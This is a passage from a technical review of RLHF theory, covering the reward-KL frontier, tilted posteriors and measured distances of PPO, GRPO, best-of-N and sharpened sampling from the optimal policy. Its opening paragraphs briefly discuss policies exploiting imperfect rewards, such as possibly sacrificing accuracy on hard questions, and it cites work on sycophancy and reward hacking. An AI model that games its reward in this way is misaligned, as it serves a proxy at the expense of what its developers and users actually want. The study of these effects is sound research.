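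The distinction depends on how closely the reward matches what the developer wants, and even a rule-based reward can match poorly. On GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues used a reward that combined correctness with correct formatting. Their unpenalized model followed the formatting rule almost perfectly but was less accurate than a model trained with their gradient penalty, which followed the rule slightly less well. In another run, on harder mathematics with a rule-based reward and no penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth of question categories rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest fifth, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0%, then to 87.9%. The later changes are about a point each and come from one run, so they are weak evidence that the policy sacrificed accuracy on hard questions to improve on easy ones.

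An answer check also doesn't measure performance on prompts outside the training set. Hong and colleagues found that training with a mathematics reward lowered scores on general image tests, and that a KL penalty made the drop smaller. Even a perfectly accurate mathematics check is only a proxy for a developer who needs general image abilities. The KL penalty preserves abilities that the check doesn't measure only to the extent that the training prompts exercise them.

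## How far trained policies measure from the posterior

Researchers can measure how far a trained policy is from π* by finding its gap below the reward–KL frontier, estimating its KL divergence from π*, or comparing its log ratios with the rewards. The results can differ for the same policy because each method misses a different kind of error.

### Three measurements

The frontier gap doesn't depend on the developer's β. Measured in nats, it equals KL(π‖π_m), where π_m is the tilted posterior with the same expected reward as π, and no other tilted posterior is closer to π. For the posterior π* at any β,

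KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_m) + KL(π_m‖π*).

This holds because log(π_m/π*) is a linear function of the reward, so its average is the same under π and π_m. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar split in a proof. The frontier gap is only the first term, so a run that stopped early can have no gap while still differing from π*.

A direct estimate covers both terms:

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π0) − E_π[r]/β + log Z.

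Samples from π are enough to estimate every term of KL(π‖π*) except log Z. The opposite divergence, KL(π*‖π), is better at detecting lost answers because it is large when π rarely produces responses that π* favours, but estimating it also requires samples from π*.

The third measurement uses the formula for π* in logarithmic form:

β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) = r(y) − β·log Z.

For responses to one prompt, the left side plotted against the reward is a straight line of slope one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states the relation for pairs of responses, where log Z cancels. If a trained policy's points lie on a line of slope s, the policy is the posterior for β/s. If the points scatter around the line, the policy is not a posterior for any β.

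The table applies all three to the running example, with π* at β = 0.5. The slope comes from a least-squares fit to responses sampled from π.

| Policy | Gap below frontier (nats) | KL(π‖π*) | KL(π*‖π) | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the way | 0 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.41 |
| W at 16.9%, A to B at 10:1 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.090 | 1.04 |
| Correct only, 3:1 | 0 | 0.185 | Infinite | None |
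| Always A | 0.288 | 0.473 | Infinite | None |

The 10:1 policy has almost the right slope, but β·log(π/π0) is 0.46 for A and −0.14 for B, even though A and B have equal rewards. The scatter therefore matters as much as the slope. The slope is undefined for the last two policies because all their responses earn the same reward.

Pooling prompts can also make the slope misleading, because each prompt has its own log Z. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts and 2 between them. Even an exact posterior then gives a pooled slope of only 0.2. A small β also produces low slopes, even without pooling. If the runs of Bai and colleagues were on the frontier at 100 nats with σ = 1, their slope at β = 0.001 would be about 0.014.

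Researchers have mostly used this relation for training. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) minimizes the squared error between the log ratio and the scaled reward minus an estimate of log Z. The error that remains after training with such a loss roughly measures how far the policy is from π*, but only on the responses in the training set.

Zhang and Ba estimate Z from the policy's own samples, weighting each by π0/π, so the estimate misses any response that π no longer produces. For the "always A" policy, every sample is A, and the estimate of log Z is 0.796 instead of 1.269. Using 0.796 in the formula for KL(π‖π*) gives a distance of exactly zero, although the true distance is 0.473 nats.

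### PPO and GRPO against a computed frontier

The most informative frontier measurement is by Monteiro Paes and colleagues (May 2026). For summarization they used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries and people's choices between them. The starting policy was a fine-tuned Pythia-1B, and the reward model was also based on Pythia-1B. For safety they used BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. The starting policy was Zephyr-7B, and the reward model was a version of it trained on safety preferences.

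They computed the frontier from 10,000 base-model responses per prompt and trained 28 policies with each RL algorithm, varying β, the learning rate and other settings. The table shows the largest reward gain within the computed frontier's KL range, which ends at 7.96 nats for TL;DR and 9.14 for BeaverTails.

| | TL;DR | Share of limit | BeaverTails | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 0.387 | 100% | 2.764 | 100% |
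| Best-of-N, N up to 10,000 | 0.385 | 99% | 2.722 | 98% |
| GRPO, best run | 0.282 | 73% | 2.117 | 77% |
| GRPO, worst run | 0.175 | 45% | 1.886 | 68% |
| PPO, best run | 0.214 | 55% | 2.084 | 75% |
| PPO, worst run | 0.011 | 3% | 0.918 | 33% |

In the main plots, PPO and GRPO were well below the frontier at every KL tested, while best-of-N stayed close to it. The plot leaves out the two noisy PPO runs mentioned earlier, so the PPO run it shows for TL;DR is one that gained only 0.187.

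The shares in the table compare maximum gains, which the runs may have reached at different KL values. The square-root pattern gives a rough conversion to nats, since a policy with a share s of the maximum gain needs only s² of the maximum KL. By this estimate, the best GRPO safety run could have reached its gain at about 5.4 nats. If it peaked at 9.14 nats, it was about 3.8 nats from the closest posterior. The plotted PPO run for TL;DR needed only 1.9 nats, so it was up to 6.1 nats away.

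A trained policy can be much farther from the posterior for the developer's own β. The best PPO safety run used β = 0.02. At that β, the reward gain minus the KL penalty is at least 2.56 for best-of-10,000, whose KL is at most 8.2 nats, and at most 2.08 for PPO. Since π* does at least as well as best-of-N on this objective, dividing the difference by β shows that the PPO policy is at least 23 nats from π*. Most of that distance is along the frontier and comes from setting a very small β and stopping long before the optimum.

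How far GRPO lands from the posterior depends on which coefficient counts as the intended one. The best TL;DR run used β = 0.07. If rewards are Gaussian, the best-of-10,000 gain implies a σ of about 0.1, and the posterior for β = 0.07 would gain only about 0.14. GRPO gained twice that, so it went past this posterior. But if the program divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, the effective coefficient was about 0.007, and the policy stopped far short of the corresponding posterior, which is about 100 nats from π0.

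### Objections to the frontier result

The frontier itself is an estimate, but too few samples make it too low, so its errors favour PPO and GRPO.

The KL values for the trained policies could also be wrong. If the plots used the incomplete KL estimate that Amini and colleagues found in common PPO libraries, they understate these values, and the true gap is again larger. The PPO sweep also lists a setting T between 0.3 and 1, probably the sampling temperature, and the best safety run used 0.7. Sampling at 0.7 draws responses from a sharper distribution than the model's own. If the KL calculation ignored this, the KL values could be too high or too low.

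Poor tuning is a more serious objection, especially for PPO. PPO's gains on TL;DR ranged from 0.011 to 0.214, which suggests that a longer search could have found better settings. The GRPO safety runs were much more alike, with gains between 1.89 and 2.12 for β from 0.003 to 0.02. Two runs with identical listed settings gained 2.104 and 1.909, so most of the variation across that sweep could be chance. An unlucky choice of β or learning rate would not easily explain why the gains stayed about 0.65 below the limit throughout the sweep.

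The gap could still come from the implementation rather than from RL itself. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list Hugging Face's TRL library among their software, and if their GRPO runs used its standard penalty, K3 in the loss, even a converged run would end somewhat below the frontier. They call the gap a "structural limitation" of current RL methods, but two implementations on two tasks, with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, are too little evidence for that. The results do show that ordinary tuning of widely used algorithms can leave a quarter to a half of the achievable gain unrealized.

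Best-of-N also takes much more compute at inference, because a trained policy generates only one response per answer. If rewards are Gaussian, best-of-N needs about 20 responses to match the plotted PPO run on TL;DR, about 250 to match the best GRPO run, and over 400 to match the best GRPO safety run. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a variant called Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses, comes even closer to the tilted posterior, but it also needs many responses per answer. The frontier result therefore shows how much better RL could be, but not that developers should replace RL with best-of-N.

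### Direct estimates of the distance

Log Z is the hard part of a direct estimate. In the earlier prompt with one good response in a million, the untrained policy is 6.19 nats from the posterior at β = 0.05. But 100,000 draws from π0 usually miss the good response, and the untrained policy then appears to match the posterior.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by bounding log Z from both sides. The logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over K draws from π0 is, in expectation, a lower bound, by Jensen's inequality. Replacing one of the K draws with an exact draw from π* gives an upper bound in expectation. If the two bounds are close, the estimate is reliable.

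In the one-in-a-million example, 100,000 draws give average bounds of about 0.8 and 8.5, so the experimenter knows the estimate is useless. With ten million draws, the bounds are 6.13 and 6.24.

An experimenter can draw exact samples from π* in two situations. When the reward has a known maximum, they can sample from π0 and keep each response with probability exp((r − maximum)/β), as in the filtering example in the first section. When the task is to fill in text before a given ending, they can let π0 write the whole text and use its ending as the given one. The beginning is then an exact sample from the posterior given that ending.

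Rare targets still need a better sampler. Zhao and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many partial responses in parallel, uses a learned function to predict which will score well, then drops the unpromising ones and copies the promising ones. When the target was stories with a more than 99% chance of being toxic, plain sampling from π0 generally failed to find any, while their method gave tight bounds.

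They then measured trained policies on three tasks. Two used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. In one, the target was toxic stories, and in the other, the model had to fill in 15 tokens before a given 10-token ending. The third task used GPT-2 Medium, with one-star reviews as the target. The reward was always a log-probability, such as a classifier's log-probability that the story is toxic, and β was 1. They compared PPO with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes KL(π*‖π) instead of KL(π‖π*).

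| Task | PPO, KL(π‖π*) | PPO, KL(π*‖π) | DPG, KL(π‖π*) | DPG, KL(π*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Filling in text | 19.37 | 14.07 | 13.27 | 4.90 |

PPO's policies were about one nat from the posterior on the two easier tasks. At β = 1, its objective on toxic stories was 0.98 below the maximum, the same loss as dividing the classifier's toxicity probability for every story by 2.7. The gap on reviews was 1.04, but this result is less certain, with a reported error of 0.31.

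Filling in text was much harder because one network had to approximate a different posterior for every ending. Averaged over 2,000 endings, PPO was more than a nat per token away from π*. Its KL(π*‖π) was almost three times DPG's, which means it gave very low probability to many beginnings that the posterior favours. Part of DPG's advantage comes from training on exact posterior samples, which were available in this task, while PPO learned only from its own samples.

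These are some of the few published distances to π* for language models, and the models are tiny by current standards. The coefficients used in RLHF define much sharper posteriors than these targets, so exact samples are unavailable and the bounds would be loose. Tang and Munos could calculate the distance exactly only because their policies chose among 100 options.

### Reasoning policies and the filtered base model

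When the reward is 0 or 1, the frontier has a simple form. If π0 solves a prompt with probability p0 and π solves it with probability p, the smallest possible KL is

p·log(p/p0) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p0)).

Raising a success rate from 10% to 90% requires a KL divergence of only 1.76 nats from the base model. Any KL beyond that is the policy's distance from the closest posterior, and it comes from changes in the relative probabilities of correct responses or of wrong ones. A developer could calculate this distance from two success rates and one KL estimate. The main comparisons of reasoning policies with their base models instead use success rates over many attempts and the likelihood of responses.

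In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) targeted the base model with all incorrect responses removed, which is the limit of the posterior as β approaches zero. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and tested it on 200 others. The GRPO baseline had no KL penalty. Their method, α-DPG, trains a model π to approximate the target π* by minimizing a divergence that approaches KL(π*‖π) as the parameter α approaches 0 and KL(π‖π*) as α approaches 1.

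A policy at the target would prove, on the first attempt, every problem the base model can prove. All the trained policies were far from this. GRPO had a much higher Pass@1 than the base model, but the base model overtook it by Pass@16. The policy with α = 0.25 had the best Pass@256 and a considerably better Pass@1 than the base model, though lower than GRPO's. The policy with α = 0.999 behaved much like GRPO.

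After GRPO, the policy failed all 256 attempts on some problems that the base model could prove. For a filtered target, KL(π*‖π) on a problem is at least log(1/p), where p is the trained policy's success rate. A policy with no success in 256 attempts probably has a p below 1.2%, which would make the divergence on that problem at least 4.4 nats. The policy with α = 0.25 failed every attempt on only three of the problems the base model could prove, as did GRPO with a strong penalty of β = 0.1. On one test problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, GRPO without a penalty wrote the same proof 16 times.

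The paper attributes the loss of diversity to the divergence, KL(π‖π*), rather than to the target, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. With β = 0, GRPO was not minimizing any divergence from a posterior, and its loss of diversity is what ordinary gradient ascent on reward would produce. GRPO with β = 0.1 does have a KL(π‖π*) objective, and it kept its coverage while improving Pass@1. The paper acknowledges that it cannot yet separate the effect of training dynamics from that of the best policy the network can represent, and suggests raising α gradually during training as a test.

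Their approximation also has limits. By their figures, each pass over the data included only three or four responses per problem from which to estimate Z. They set a floor of 0.0001 on Z and clipped large ratios, so on problems that the base model almost never solves, the method's effective target is not exactly the filtered model.

### Reasoning policies and the sharpened base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether RL does more than make a base model's likely responses even more likely. Without using a reward or any training, they sampled from a distribution proportional to π0(y)^α, where π0 is the base distribution and α = 4.

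The sharpened distribution is a tilted posterior. Since π0^α = π0·exp((α − 1)·log π0), its reward is the response's log-probability under π0, and its β is 1/(α − 1), or 1/3 for α = 4. It can differ greatly from the posterior for correctness. In the running example, W is the most likely response, so sharpening with α = 4 raises its probability from 60% to 94%. It also makes A 81 times as likely as B. Sharpening improves accuracy only where the base model's most likely responses tend to be right.

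It also differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens each next-token distribution separately, as *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) stresses. Sampling exactly from the sharpened distribution over whole responses is infeasible, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to the relative likelihoods of the two versions. On mathematics this took about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

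The GRPO policies were trained on MATH and tested on 500 held-out MATH problems (MATH500) and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table gives accuracy in percent for one response per problem.

| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Sharpened | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
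| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, sharpening achieved about 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH500 and beat GRPO on programming. The Phi comparison is less useful because GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming. Given several attempts per MATH500 problem, sharpened sampling from Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems than GRPO did.

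Similar accuracy does not mean that GRPO produced the sharpened distribution. Karan and Du plotted the likelihood of each method's responses under the base model, and GRPO's were concentrated more tightly at the highest likelihoods than the sharpened samples were. But correct responses tend to have higher likelihoods, so keeping only the base model's correct responses would shift the distribution in the same direction. Separating this effect from sharpening would require plotting those responses too.

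An experimenter could settle the question by fitting log(π/π0) against log π0 among the correct responses to one prompt. The slope is 0 for the posterior with a 0/1 reward and 3 for the sharpened distribution with α = 4. In the running example, gradient ascent without a penalty gives a slope of about 1.4 at 97% accuracy, when A is 14 times as likely as B. So this training partly sharpens the distribution over correct answers while removing the wrong ones. A similar slope in real reasoning models would explain the concentration that Karan and Du observed.

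The sharpened samples are approximate too. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard sampler takes a lot of computation and converges slowly because it wastes steps rewriting text from positions where the next token is nearly certain. Accuracy in Karan and Du's runs levelled off at about ten rewriting steps per block of text, but stable accuracy does not prove that the samples came from the intended distribution.

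### Frontier-scale models

There appears to be no published estimate of these distances for a frontier-scale model. The measured policies have at most 7 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues' √KL plots cover models with up to 52 billion, but they do not show how far those models were below the reward–KL frontier.

Outsiders cannot fill this gap, because all three measurements need the probability of the same response under both the trained policy and π0. Hwang and colleagues note that full log-probabilities are generally unavailable for proprietary models. Outsiders also lack the pre-RL checkpoint and the reward function.

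Developers have all of these. A frontier estimate with 1,000 base-model responses to each of 300 prompts takes 300,000 responses, while Cheng and colleagues' mathematics runs generated about 1.6 million during training. The estimate would be reliable only up to a KL of a few nats. For reasoning RL with a 0/1 reward, the success-rate formula has no such limit, but it needs enough base-model samples to measure the success rate on hard prompts.
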